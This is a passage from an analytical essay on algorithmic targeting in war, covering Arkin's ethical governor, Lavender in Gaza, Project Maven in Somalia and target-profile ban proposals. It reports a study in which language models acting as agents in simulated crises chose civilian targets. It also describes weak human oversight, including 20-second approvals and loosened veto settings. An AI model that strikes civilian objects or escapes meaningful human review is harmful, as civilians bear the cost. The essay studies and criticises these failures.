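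Someone writing a points rule could imitate a veto by deducting more points than a target could ever collect. But if someone later added a criterion, the total might exceed the deduction, and the protection would disappear without anyone having decided to remove it. The governor's clearest advantage over the scoring rules in the earlier cases is that its separate prohibitions cannot be lost this way.

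A veto based on one wrong map entry can stop a lawful attack, and an enemy who learns the rule can use it for protection. After the photograph appeared, defense officials told reporters that they could not promise always to avoid religious sites, because militants often sought cover in them.

### The convoy and the taxi

In the second scenario, an enemy convoy stood close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The drone had orders to engage convoys, and no prohibition applied. The governor found a point from which the drone could drop a 500-pound bomb without damaging either building, and it approved the attack, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

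The order of the search helped produce that result. The program started with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tried a weaker one only if it found no acceptable release point. In the invented figures, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away, while a missile had a 20% chance and could hurt civilians up to 20 feet away. The missile would probably have spared the taxi, but the program never tested it because it had already found an acceptable way to drop the bomb. The program therefore minimised harm only among the ways of dropping the bomb, rather than among all the ways of attacking the convoy.

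The result also depended on a table that Arkin and his colleagues had made up for the demonstration:

| Military value of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

They gave the convoy a value of 2. If the value had been 1, the program would have rejected that use of the bomb. For a target valued at 5, the table sets no upper limit on civilian deaths, since "high" is the top category. A valuable enough target can therefore outweigh civilian deaths, as it would in a points total, and only places on the prohibited list, such as hospitals, have absolute protection.

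To compare release points, the program also needed a single figure for harm that combined damage to buildings with deaths among civilians, fighters and friendly troops. Somebody has to decide how much building damage is equivalent to one death, but the published algorithm does not give that rate.

### Arkin's case for the machine

Arkin compares his machine with human soldiers and doesn't claim that it would be perfect. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) describes the aim as robots that can "perhaps act more humanely than humans do under highly stressful conditions". A frightened soldier may shoot at a figure in a doorway because waiting could get him killed, and a soldier who has just lost a friend may want revenge. A robot doesn't need to protect its own life and has nobody to avenge, so it can wait until the figure comes into the light. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner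 (2016) argued that robots that look after children and the elderly need moral standards too.

This is a good argument about soldiers in danger. American troops in Vietnam who judged villagers by how they walked or stood were often afraid and sometimes angry, and a machine would have been neither. The argument applies less well to the drone strikes in the previous section. The crews who watched Zemari Ahmadi were not themselves in danger from him, but they still misread what he was doing. They needed to identify him correctly, and the governor would have taken their identification as an input.

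People also disagree about whether it is enough for a robot to behave better than soldiers. Arkin's project began with an online survey of roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public. Of the respondents, 66% wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier, and 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare and covert operations. The typical respondent was an educated man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so the figures do not represent the public, but this bias would, if anything, have made the answers more favourable to robots.

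Some critics would still object if such a system performed well. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow bases his objection on the respect that people owe even to their enemies. He concedes that what counts as respect is largely a matter of convention, which makes the case weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but he considers it strong enough to justify a prohibition.

### Turning "excessive" into a number

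The program used the limit on harm as a substitute for judging whether civilian harm would be "excessive", as the rule of proportionality requires. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, divides this judgement into a hard part, deciding whether an attack is justified, and an easy part, choosing a weapon and a way of using it that reduce harm once somebody has made that decision. The governor's search handles only the easy part. For the hard part, the program looks up an answer written before the mission by a person who didn't know about the taxi.

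Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues that the law requires a person to weigh each case, much as a court must hear a defendant before passing sentence. He thinks a better table would not help, because nobody can finish the weighing before the facts are known. Military practice counts somewhat against him, since officers already work with casualty limits set in advance. But an officer can look at a particular taxi and decide that the limit is wrong.

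Even plainer legal terms changed when Arkin's team turned them into conditions. The law forbids attacks on cultural property, but the program checked whether the target was near such property, so a programmer had to decide how near. The program's rule on hospitals had no exceptions, although under the Geneva Conventions a hospital can lose its protection, after a warning, if one side uses it to harm the other. To include that exception, a programmer would have to define both the harmful use and an adequate warning. Both simplifications make the program more cautious, and Arkin could fairly reply that a machine may be stricter than the law. But a programmer can't simplify "excessive" in the same cautious way without making the program reject every attack that might hurt a civilian.

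In an interview with Robohub, Arkin said that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". That is true of a mission boundary or a list of hospitals, but explicit rules are also the ones soldiers find easiest to follow.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, looked for moral choices that no program could make. They relied on the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. If the right choice depends on the answer, no program can be guaranteed to make it every time. But a soldier could not work out the answer either, so the result has little bearing on whether machines would do better or worse than people.

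### Who chooses the numbers

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, considers attempts to handle robot morality by algorithm "both misleading and dangerous". One of his objections is that Arkin's comparison of the ethical governor to Watt's steam-engine governor overlooks clashes of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself. An army, however, wants its drone to destroy targets, and each veto by the ethical governor prevents it from destroying one.

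In the prototype, Arkin's team stored the laws of war in a long-term memory, and changing them required permission from two people. The rules for a particular mission were in a short-term memory, and each rule had a switch that recorded whether it was active. The team described no two-person check for the certainty threshold, the target's military value or the mission's rules. A commander frustrated by too many vetoes could therefore avoid one by raising the convoy's military value from 1 to 2, without changing the stored laws.

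Arkin's answer is to make people accountable for these choices. Each rule came with a plain description of its origin, the program displayed which rule had blocked an attack, and it would not run until somebody had accepted responsibility. An investigator could therefore find out who had set the value at 2, which nobody could do for the weights in Beware. But the record would not show whether 2 was right, and the army that chose the number would probably run the investigation.

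Matthias doubted that such safeguards could be enough. He told Reisener and Lehr (2012), in *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch*, that autonomous war robots would be defensible only in an alternative universe.

### Recognising surrender and injury

Soldiers may not attack a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. If a prohibition had blocked an attack and the target had surrendered or was wounded, the governor's algorithm changed his status to non-combatant and sent friendly forces an instruction to take him prisoner. Neither the funeral nor the convoy scenario tested this step.

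The step depends on sensors to detect surrender, but they can detect only proxies for it, such as raised hands or a rifle on the ground. A man lying still may be dead, unconscious or taking aim. Officials and lawmakers could not agree about the two survivors of the first boat strike, even with time to consider the case. Sharkey has argued that sensors cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians. Surrender is harder to detect, because the same person changes from a lawful target to a protected one within seconds.

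Failing to detect a surrender or an injury is also more dangerous than detecting one by mistake, because someone the sensors classify as an enemy remains a target unless they detect that he has surrendered or is hurt.

Arkin's best reply is that a machine can risk giving people the benefit of the doubt. If a fighter only pretends to surrender, the army loses a robot, and nobody dies. The design also allowed the drone to gather more information when its certainty was too low to attack. This would help when the sensor readings were uncertain, but not when a wounded man was misidentified as an active fighter with high certainty.

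### From a program to a grade

Two scenarios are very few for a program of this kind. Just 20 yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways (2²⁰), and a rule that works for one combination may fail for another. Fleischman's *Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* (2015) reviews the governor partly from a software engineering standpoint and rejects such weapons.

Arkin took testing more seriously in his later work. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which he wrote with Wagner and colleagues, describes a way to grade weapons before an army uses them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work, and two of the co-authors were from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Testers would run many simulated variants of a mission and combine three assessments: how ethically difficult the mission is, what the weapon's design and test records show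 it can do, and how it behaves in the simulations. A grade of 0 means the proposed use is illegal. A grade of 1 means minimal compliance with the law, as a military lawyer defines it, and higher grades represent percentage improvements on that baseline.

Nothing can raise the grade of an illegal use above 0, so illegality still acts as a veto. Above 0, the grade has the same weakness as other scores, because it is hard to say what 20% better than legal would mean, or whether fewer civilian deaths in one variant should make up for more in another. The system was still under development, and the paper gives no test results.

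Arkin has also come to treat the law as a minimum. The paper adds letters to the grade for ethical abilities that go beyond the law, such as deliberately reducing civilian harm or helping with hard choices. For example, if a child soldier opens fire, the law may allow a soldier to shoot back, but the weapon should check whether there is another course of action.

The main illustration is still the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. As in 2009, the scenario begins after the drone has correctly identified the convoy as the enemy's. The new tests would at least record how well a weapon senses its targets, which was assumed in the original demonstration.

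### Testing language models

Armies are also trying out large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, to draft plans and suggest targets. Nobody writes a list of conditions for such a model, so researchers have to infer its standards from what it does. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) used three general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1) as agents in 90 simulated crises in three regions. He counted how often they chose civilian and dual-use targets, and scored the civilian casualties their choices implied.

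All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. The difference between the most and least restrained was large:

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Average casualty score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 3.47 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 17.6 |

Across the models, the average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns of a simulation to 27.7 in the late ones. A fixed limit such as *L*(*v*) would have stayed the same unless somebody changed it. Drinkall concludes that an army choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. Someone had to write that choice into the governor as a number between 1 and 5, but with a language model nobody may know what the choice was until testers count the strikes.

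These results do not predict how a military system would behave. The models were off-the-shelf versions that newer ones have since replaced, and Drinkall does not claim that they represent systems adapted for war. He also had no list of correct decisions to compare with the models' choices, since experts disagree about what a commander should do in a crisis. The strikes on civilian objects are the strongest evidence, because the law forbids them outright. A governor with the right prohibition would have blocked those strikes if someone had already labelled the objects as civilian.

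## Lavender in Gaza: what people still decide when a machine learns the weights

Lavender is a program that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to rate residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and officers used the ratings to choose whom to bomb. A machine-learning algorithm, not a person, set the program's weights, using data on people whom Israeli intelligence already considered members.

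Learning can fix some faults in hand-written rules. With enough good examples, an algorithm can learn that a rifle means little where most households own one. It can also adjust for signs that usually appear together, which the designers of the hamlet scores in Vietnam counted twice. But people still had to choose Lavender's examples, the facts it could use, the rating at which someone became a target, and how many bystanders they would allow to die with him.

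### Two accounts of one system

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published with the Hebrew news site Local Call on 3 April 2024. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such systems and served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

The sources said Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Four of them said it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, the army let officers act on these marks without examining the intelligence behind them. B., a senior officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on each person.

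Before the war, an officer who wanted to bomb someone at home had to gather evidence that the person was a senior commander and find out where he lived and when he was there. The list of such targets had only a few dozen names. After 7 October, the officers said, the army treated every member of Hamas's military wing as such a target, whatever his rank. Analysts could not investigate tens of thousands of people in the old way, so the army turned to software.

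The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It denied to the Guardian that it used an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives required analysts to examine every target independently. In a later statement, the IDF called it "completely false" that such tools selected targets autonomously or that the army used them for unlawful strikes.

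Fortune (2024) said it could not verify what the six officers said. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, argues that nobody outside the IDF can settle the matter unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The officers said that people approved each attack, but only after a check too short to be useful. A directive could require a more thorough check, and officers under pressure could still ignore it.

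The army's denial that it had any predictive system is harder to accept. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a presentation on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", according to Human Rights Watch. The organisation believes the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology. The officer, whom the army identifies only as Col. Yoav, said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He was speaking months before the war, when he had no reason to exaggerate a scandal. His lecture does not show how officers used the ratings after 7 October, and the six witnesses remain the main source on that.

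### Learning from one kind of example

The tool in the lecture used positive-unlabelled learning. A spam filter usually learns from messages that people have marked as spam and messages they have marked as genuine. The Israeli tool's only labelled examples were people whom the army considered militants. Everyone else in Gaza was unlabelled, a mixture of civilians and of militants whom intelligence had not yet found.

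From such data an algorithm can learn who resembles the people on the list. To get from resemblance to a probability takes a further step. Let *s* be the share of people with a certain pattern of behaviour who are on the list, and *c* the share of all militants who are on it. If militants with this pattern are as likely to be on the list as any other militants, then the share of people with the pattern who are militants is

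*p* = *s* / *c*

If 5% of people with the pattern are on the list, and the list covers a quarter of all militants, then 20% of people with the pattern are militants. If the list covers half of all militants, only 10% are. Nobody can know the share covered, *c*, without knowing how many militants there are, so the rating depends on somebody's estimate.

The list was also unlikely to be a representative sample of militants. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. A list of the militants known to intelligence would therefore contain too many commanders and too many people who were careless with their phones. Commanders and clinic managers are both in touch with many people who don't know each other, so a model that has learned from commanders could rate a clinic manager above a young rifleman who contacts few people.

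Col. Yoav cited the discovery of Hamas missile squad commanders during the May 2021 fighting as a success. Commanders are probably the militants who most resemble the people on such a list, so finding them is weak evidence of how well the tool would find riflemen.

The mathematics works when its assumptions hold and somebody tests the results, so Human Rights Watch was too harsh on it in concluding that the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". Its legal objection is stronger. A high rating creates a presumption that a person is a target, even though the law presumes he is a civilian, and it does so based on conduct that may be neither illegal nor threatening.

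### Who counted as an operative

The algorithm learned to recognise militants by using the people the army put on the list as examples. A source who had worked with the data scientists told +972 that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, who fight fires and dig people out of rubble. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting Israel, so many people worked for it without belonging to its armed wing.

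Such a choice affects more people than the workers themselves. Rescue crews phone one another at all hours and hurry towards explosions. An algorithm trained on these crews as examples of militants may learn to treat those habits as suspicious and give high ratings to ambulance drivers and volunteers who have never worked for Hamas. The source also objected that training on civilians' communication patterns made Lavender more likely to pick out other civilians.

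Another officer wondered whether someone who helps Hamas without pay, or someone who left it years ago, counts as an operative. This is a question of definition, which more data cannot settle. Lawyers disagree about which members of an armed group an enemy may attack, as the first section described, but under either view, being paid by a Hamas ministry does not make a firefighter a member of the military wing.

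Human Rights Watch also worried about the source of the labels. In the West Bank, the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups" and detained people merely for belonging to them. If analysts used definitions that broad to label the training data, a targeting tool would learn to find activists.

### When the signs change their meaning

People also decided what information the algorithm could use. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, Yossi Sariel, who headed Unit 8200, described a "target machine" much like Lavender. His examples of features that could raise a rating included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, getting a new phone every few months, and moving house often. He wrote that people would choose the features at first and the machine would later find others. The book does not mention Lavender, so it is unclear whether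 Lavender used these features.

On 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave within 24 hours. Moving house had been unusual, but now the army had ordered it. People also lost their phones, lent them, or passed them to relatives.

An invented example shows how this affects a learned weight. Under Bayes's rule, each sign should multiply the odds that a person is a militant by the factor in the last column.

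| Sign | Civilians who show it | Militants who show it | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New address, before the war | 3% | 30% | 10 |
| New phone, before the war | 5% | 25% | 5 |
| New address, after the evacuation order | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| New phone, after the evacuation order | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Suppose a man has a 2% chance of being a militant before anyone considers these signs. He flees south and borrows a phone. If the program still uses the pre-war factors, it multiplies the odds by 50 and puts his chance at about 50%. His chance is still 2%, because the two signs no longer separate militants from anyone else. If the signs are independent, both appear in 150 of every 100,000 civilians before the war and in 30,000 once it starts.

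The factor could even fall below 1. If fighters stayed in the north while families left, a new address would become a sign that someone was a civilian, and a program still using the old weight would raise that person's score when it should lower it.

If the change raised everyone's rating equally, their ranking would stay the same, but many more people would cross a fixed threshold. Officers could have raised the threshold to compensate. The army could also have retrained the model, but it would have needed new data, collected under the new conditions, on people it knew to be militants. If it had used people it had already killed as suspects, without checking who they were, the model's past mistakes would have become part of its training data.

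### A threshold that followed demand

Officers reportedly changed the threshold to get more targets, not to protect displaced people. B. said that on days when the system produced no targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at the officers to bring more. At times the army defined an operative more broadly, and the machine then flagged civil defence workers and police officers. The number of people flagged rose and fell with the threshold, peaking at 37,000.

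In Vietnam, Phoenix's managers set quotas, and district offices met them by arresting minor helpers. The pressure in Gaza was similar, but an officer with a rating system can get more names by lowering the cutoff, without looking for anyone, because everyone in the territory already has a rating. Another source said that when the pace of attacks slowed, he added about 1,200 people to a tracking system "totally of my own accord". He later thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to have made.

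Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the scholars Renic and Schwarz, who concluded from the reports that the purpose of such systems was "target expansion, not refinement". RUSI's commentary likewise found that the army had used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy. The testimony supports both judgements about the early weeks of the war, though the same software could have produced a short list if the army had set a high, fixed threshold.

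Nobody outside the army knows how many of the 37,000 the army attacked. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, after which the army wanted to save its bombs. Another said that a few weeks into the war, the tracking systems came to include everyone Lavender had marked. These accounts probably can't both be right, especially since the army reportedly approved sweeping use of the list only after two weeks.

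### What "90% accurate" could mean

Before that approval, intelligence staff reportedly checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that it was right about 90% of them. Because the sample included only marked people, this figure should be Lavender's precision, the share of marked people who really were militants. If the same rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants.

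The size of the sample matters little. With 300 people, the margin of error would be between 3 and 4 percentage points either way, so roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on the list would be there by mistake.

A much larger uncertainty is what the checkers counted as correct. +972 first describes the result as accuracy in identifying someone's "affiliation with Hamas", and later as accuracy in identifying members of its military wing. If the checkers used the loose definition from the training data, they would have counted a rescue worker as correctly identified. That definition would then have put more civilians on the list without lowering the accuracy figure.

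A sample taken at one threshold does not cover the people officers add by lowering it, against whom the evidence is weaker. Apart from the reported 90%, the percentages in the second and third rows of this table are invented, as is the number of people added later.

| What the 90% might describe | Non-militants among 37,000 |
|---|---|
| Members of the military wing, at every threshold used | 3,700 |
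| Anyone affiliated with Hamas, a quarter of whom did civilian work | about 12,000 |
| The first 20,000 people, with 50% precision among 17,000 added later | 10,500 |

In the third row, an officer who attacks one of the people added later has an even chance of being wrong, although the official figure is still 90%.

The reported numbers rule out another reading of "90% accurate", that the program sorts 90% of militants and 90% of civilians correctly. If Gaza had 30,000 militants, such a program would mark 27,000 of them along with 227,000 other people, a precision of about 11%. The resulting list of 254,000 people would be almost seven times as long as the one the officers described.

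Even when the list is correct, a bomb may kill someone who is not on it. B. said that most of the mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", whom the army then bombed at home with his family. Checking the militant's name would not have revealed the mistake. Other errors involved people who shared a name and nickname with a militant. Human Rights Watch considers a phone an unreliable proxy for its owner, and adds that locating phones from cell towers is too imprecise for attacks on individuals.

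If the checkers consulted the same phone records as the program, they would have tended to repeat its mistakes. The investigators of the Radda wedding strike had a similar problem, because they studied the footage that had led to the strike.

### Twenty seconds

The officers said that before bombing a junior suspect's house, they had to confirm only that the target was a man, usually by listening to his voice. The armed wings have no women, so a woman's voice meant the machine had made a mistake.

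This check removes some errors. If 10% of the marks are wrong and half of those are of women, it cuts the error rate to about 5%. But the most common mistakes the officers described, such as a phone passed to a brother, mostly concerned men, and an officer cannot tell from a man's voice whether he is a fighter. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The length of the list explains much of the haste. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At one hour each, the job would take one person more than 18 working years, or 75 people about three months. An army that had decided to kill thousands of junior fighters in a few weeks did not have time to examine each of them properly, as it would have with a shorter list.

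One officer defended the short check by saying that nobody has time in war to investigate every junior militant, so the army must accept some mistakes. That is true in an ordinary battle, where soldiers cannot investigate the people shooting at them. It is less persuasive when the target is a man asleep at home and the attacker may lose little by waiting another day for better evidence.

B. made the better argument that everyone around him had lost someone on 7 October, and he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism than a soldier who lost a friend". Ronald Arkin made much the same case for robots that feel no anger. A program has the real advantage of applying the same weights to everybody. But the people who set the threshold and the limits on civilian deaths were as angry as everyone else. B. recalled the early atmosphere as "painful and vindictive" and the rules as very lenient.

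People may also question a machine's output less than a colleague's judgment. Human Rights Watch cites studies of "automation bias", the habit of trusting a computer because it seems neutral, sometimes even when other evidence contradicts it. B. said officers in his unit checked for errors at first but stopped once they found the system was usually right.

### How many others could die

The army preferred to attack suspects at home because they were easiest to find there. A program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked the phones of marked people and alerted an officer when one of those people entered the family house. According to three officers, the army used only unguided bombs against junior suspects to save more expensive ones, and the unguided bombs usually destroyed the whole building.

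Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect. The limit was the same whatever the suspect's age or importance. B. said the limit later dropped to five, which made attacks difficult because whole families were at home, and then went up again. The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander. The IDF told +972 that it assessed the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each attack individually, and did not attack when the harm would be excessive.

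For comparison, Peter Gersten, an American general in the war against Islamic State, said his forces could accept 30 civilian deaths in a strike on Osama bin Laden, but typically none in a strike on a low-level commander. He needed special permission for an attack that might kill 15.

The limit on civilian deaths mattered more than the accuracy of the ratings. Suppose that the army carries out 1,000 attacks on junior suspects, and each kills its target and the largest number of civilians allowed:

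| Civilian deaths allowed per attack | If 90% of targets are fighters | If all targets are fighters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 900 fighters, 20,100 civilians | 1,000 fighters, 20,000 civilians |
| 15 | 900 fighters, 15,100 civilians | 1,000 fighters, 15,000 civilians |
| 5 | 900 fighters, 5,100 civilians | 1,000 fighters, 5,000 civilians |

Correcting every error in the ratings would spare 100 civilians in each row, while lowering the limit from 15 to five would spare 10,000. Real attacks would often have killed fewer people than the limit, but the comparison holds unless the average was very low. One officer, A., gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians, and said that most of those killed in such attacks were women and children.

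To apply any limit, the army also had to estimate how many people were in the building. +972 reported that automated software got this wrong, and B. said that in the first week officers didn't really count. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently published by accident, including what looked like figures for projecting civilian harm. The population numbers matched a ten-year-old census. The war had displaced most of the population, so even a recent census would have been a poor guide to where people were sleeping.

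### Lebanon, 2026

Israel has since used similar methods against Hezbollah, the armed movement and political party in Lebanon. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* reported on the killing of Ahmad Turmus, a 62-year-old from the border village of Talloosah. In February, an Israeli officer phoned him while he was visiting relatives and asked whether he wanted to die alone or with the people around him, and Turmus said "Alone" and hung up.

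The officer knew he was calling Turmus, but Israel and Turmus's family disagree about what Turmus did. His family said he was a former fighter who had moved to administrative work, dealing with residents on Hezbollah's behalf and helping repair crews get the village running again. Israel said he was working on "military and financial matters" to rebuild Hezbollah's infrastructure. If he was a member who did only administrative or financial work, he would be a lawful target on the American view of the law but not on the Red Cross's, and data about his phone could not settle which view is right.

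An anonymous AI specialist who had worked with defence firms described to the newspaper what might have raised Turmus's rating. Turmus lived in a village that supported Hezbollah, and drones watched it constantly. One of his sons had been a Hezbollah fighter, and another was injured when Israel detonated the group's pagers in 2024. The specialist was reconstructing what probably happened, and the newspaper said it was unclear what had moved Turmus from surveillance to the kill list, so his case is only weak evidence about the algorithm.

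Vasji Badalic, a criminologist in Slovenia who has studied targeting by metadata, told the newspaper that relatives, propagandists and people who handle money often have communication patterns similar to those of fighters. A program that compares patterns will therefore tend to flag them too. He asked where the army sets the threshold between combatants and civilians, and Israel has published no answer.

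According to the newspaper, AI-assisted targeting has also helped Israel kill Hezbollah foot soldiers, field commanders and the group's secretary general. Mounir Shehadeh, a retired Lebanese general, credited this partly to two decades of Israeli access to Lebanese phone subscriber and vehicle records. Success against a group that Israel had penetrated so deeply doesn't show that the methods would work where Israel knows less.

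Hezbollah has responded with smaller units and safer but less convenient ways of communicating. Each change makes its fighters look less like the examples a program learned from, so a program that nobody retrains would miss more of them and flag a larger share of the people who still use ordinary phones. In Gaza, by contrast, displacement could have made civilians look more like the militants in the training examples.

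The Los Angeles Times also mentioned a learned system that had been tested more convincingly. Raven Sentry, which the American military used in Afghanistan, predicted where insurgents would attack from reports going back to the 1980s and details such as street lighting. By 2021 about 70% of its predictions were correct, which made it roughly as accurate as human analysts. Its users could check each prediction by seeing whether an attack happened, but it is much harder to find out whether a dead man belonged to an armed group.

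### Project Maven in Somalia

Supporters of military AI often argue that it will reduce civilian deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) tries to test this claim against the record. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm in war, published it on 18 November 2026. Project Maven is an American programme that trains algorithms to find people and vehicles in drone footage and other images. Its findings help people choose targets, but it does not rate how likely a person is to belong to a group, as Lavender reportedly did.

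One case in the article shows the difference between detecting something and understanding it. In October 2019, while American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven correctly detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

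For Somalia, Airwars compared the two years before Maven's arrival in December 2017 with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
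| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The third row follows from the first two. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the greater number of strikes, and about 19 from strikes that were deadlier on average.

The evidence that strikes became less careful is weak. One in seven of the 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of the 153 is about 31. If the true rate had not changed, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in four. The increase in the number of strikes is much clearer, and it fits Maven's aim of finding more targets faster.

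It also has another explanation. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who had led American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2019) that the change led to strikes the military would not have carried out before. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes. Those nine months fall in the "before" period, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the new rules from those of the new software.

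Shabibi fairly concluded only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and acknowledged that other factors had contributed to the rise. The figures don't show that Maven increased harm either, but they count against any confident claim that it made strikes safer.

According to Katrina Manson's book on Maven, as Bot Mutiny relays it, the project's first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since the models first learned from thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. As with Lavender, "accuracy" could refer to either missed objects or false alarms. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

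Palantir, which took a leading role in Maven after Google left the project in 2018, replied that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article contained no response from the Pentagon. Earlier in the year, a military spokesperson had told Airwars that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes (*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). Without records of which strikes used AI, neither Airwars nor the Pentagon can compare them with the rest.

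## Proposals to limit the descriptions a weapon may use to find people

Officers had to approve Lavender's suggestions, however briefly, but some weapons, once switched on, attack whatever matches a stored description without further approval. Governments have debated limits on such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, including whether the description may ever fit a person. In a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes, Article 36, a British organisation that works for public scrutiny of weapons, proposed that any new rules should apply to the description itself. It calls this description a target profile, meaning the set of sensed conditions under which a weapon applies force.

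Someone who uses a weapon with a target profile chooses what kind of thing to attack, but the weapon's sensors determine where and when the attack happens. With an ordinary gun or bomb, the person chooses the place and time too.

Landmines are the simplest example. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than about 10 kg, and an anti-vehicle mine under more than about 150 kg. The anti-personnel mine is meant to hit enemy soldiers, but its spring responds only to pressure, so it also explodes under a child or a goat. Other weapons respond to the heat of an engine, the sound of a ship or a radar echo. A sensor can measure an engine's heat, but not whether the lorry belongs to an army. Every profile therefore covers some things its author did not mean to attack, and Moyes calls a profile "only an approximation of intent".

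The mismatch between the description a weapon uses and the targets its user intends can be small. A torpedo set to recognise the sound of one particular warship will rarely attack anything else, because few other things sound like it. A weapon that looks for warm engines will attack buses as readily as tanks. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from civilian roads, but the commander won't know if testers try it only on armoured vehicles and then report that it attacks armoured vehicles.

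### Missiles and people

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, has been shooting at incoming missiles without an operator's input since 1980. A target profile suits this task because the features the radar detects are closely tied to what makes the target lawful. Almost nothing civilian flies fast and straight at a warship, and a missile cannot surrender. But a profile for missiles can still be too broad, as Patriot's generic criteria were in 2003.

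A person is a lawful target because of a role or an act, and body heat and shape don't reveal either. As with Arkin's governor, there is also the problem that a person's legal status can change within seconds, when a soldier surrenders or a civilian picks up a rifle and fires. In a war between two regular armies, a camera could detect the enemy's uniform, which is a much better sign of a lawful target than body heat, but medics and soldiers too badly wounded to fight wear it too.

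Some governments have suggested exceptions, so that a weapon attacks anything matching its target profile unless something matching a second profile, such as an ambulance, is nearby. Arkin's ethical governor worked in much the same way. Moyes objects that this reverses the legal presumption of civilian status, because it protects only the people and things that someone thought to list and that the sensors can recognise. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and mud can cover a red cross. He also fears that commanders would rely on the exceptions and use such weapons in places they would otherwise avoid. He accepts a simpler case, a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire.

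### The case for a ban

Article 36 would prohibit profiles that represent people in any form. A Red Cross working paper (ICRC, 2026) similarly recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and limiting the rest to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and missiles, which are military however they are being used. A house can become a lawful target if fighters use it as a base, but a weapon can't detect that use from the house's heat or outline.

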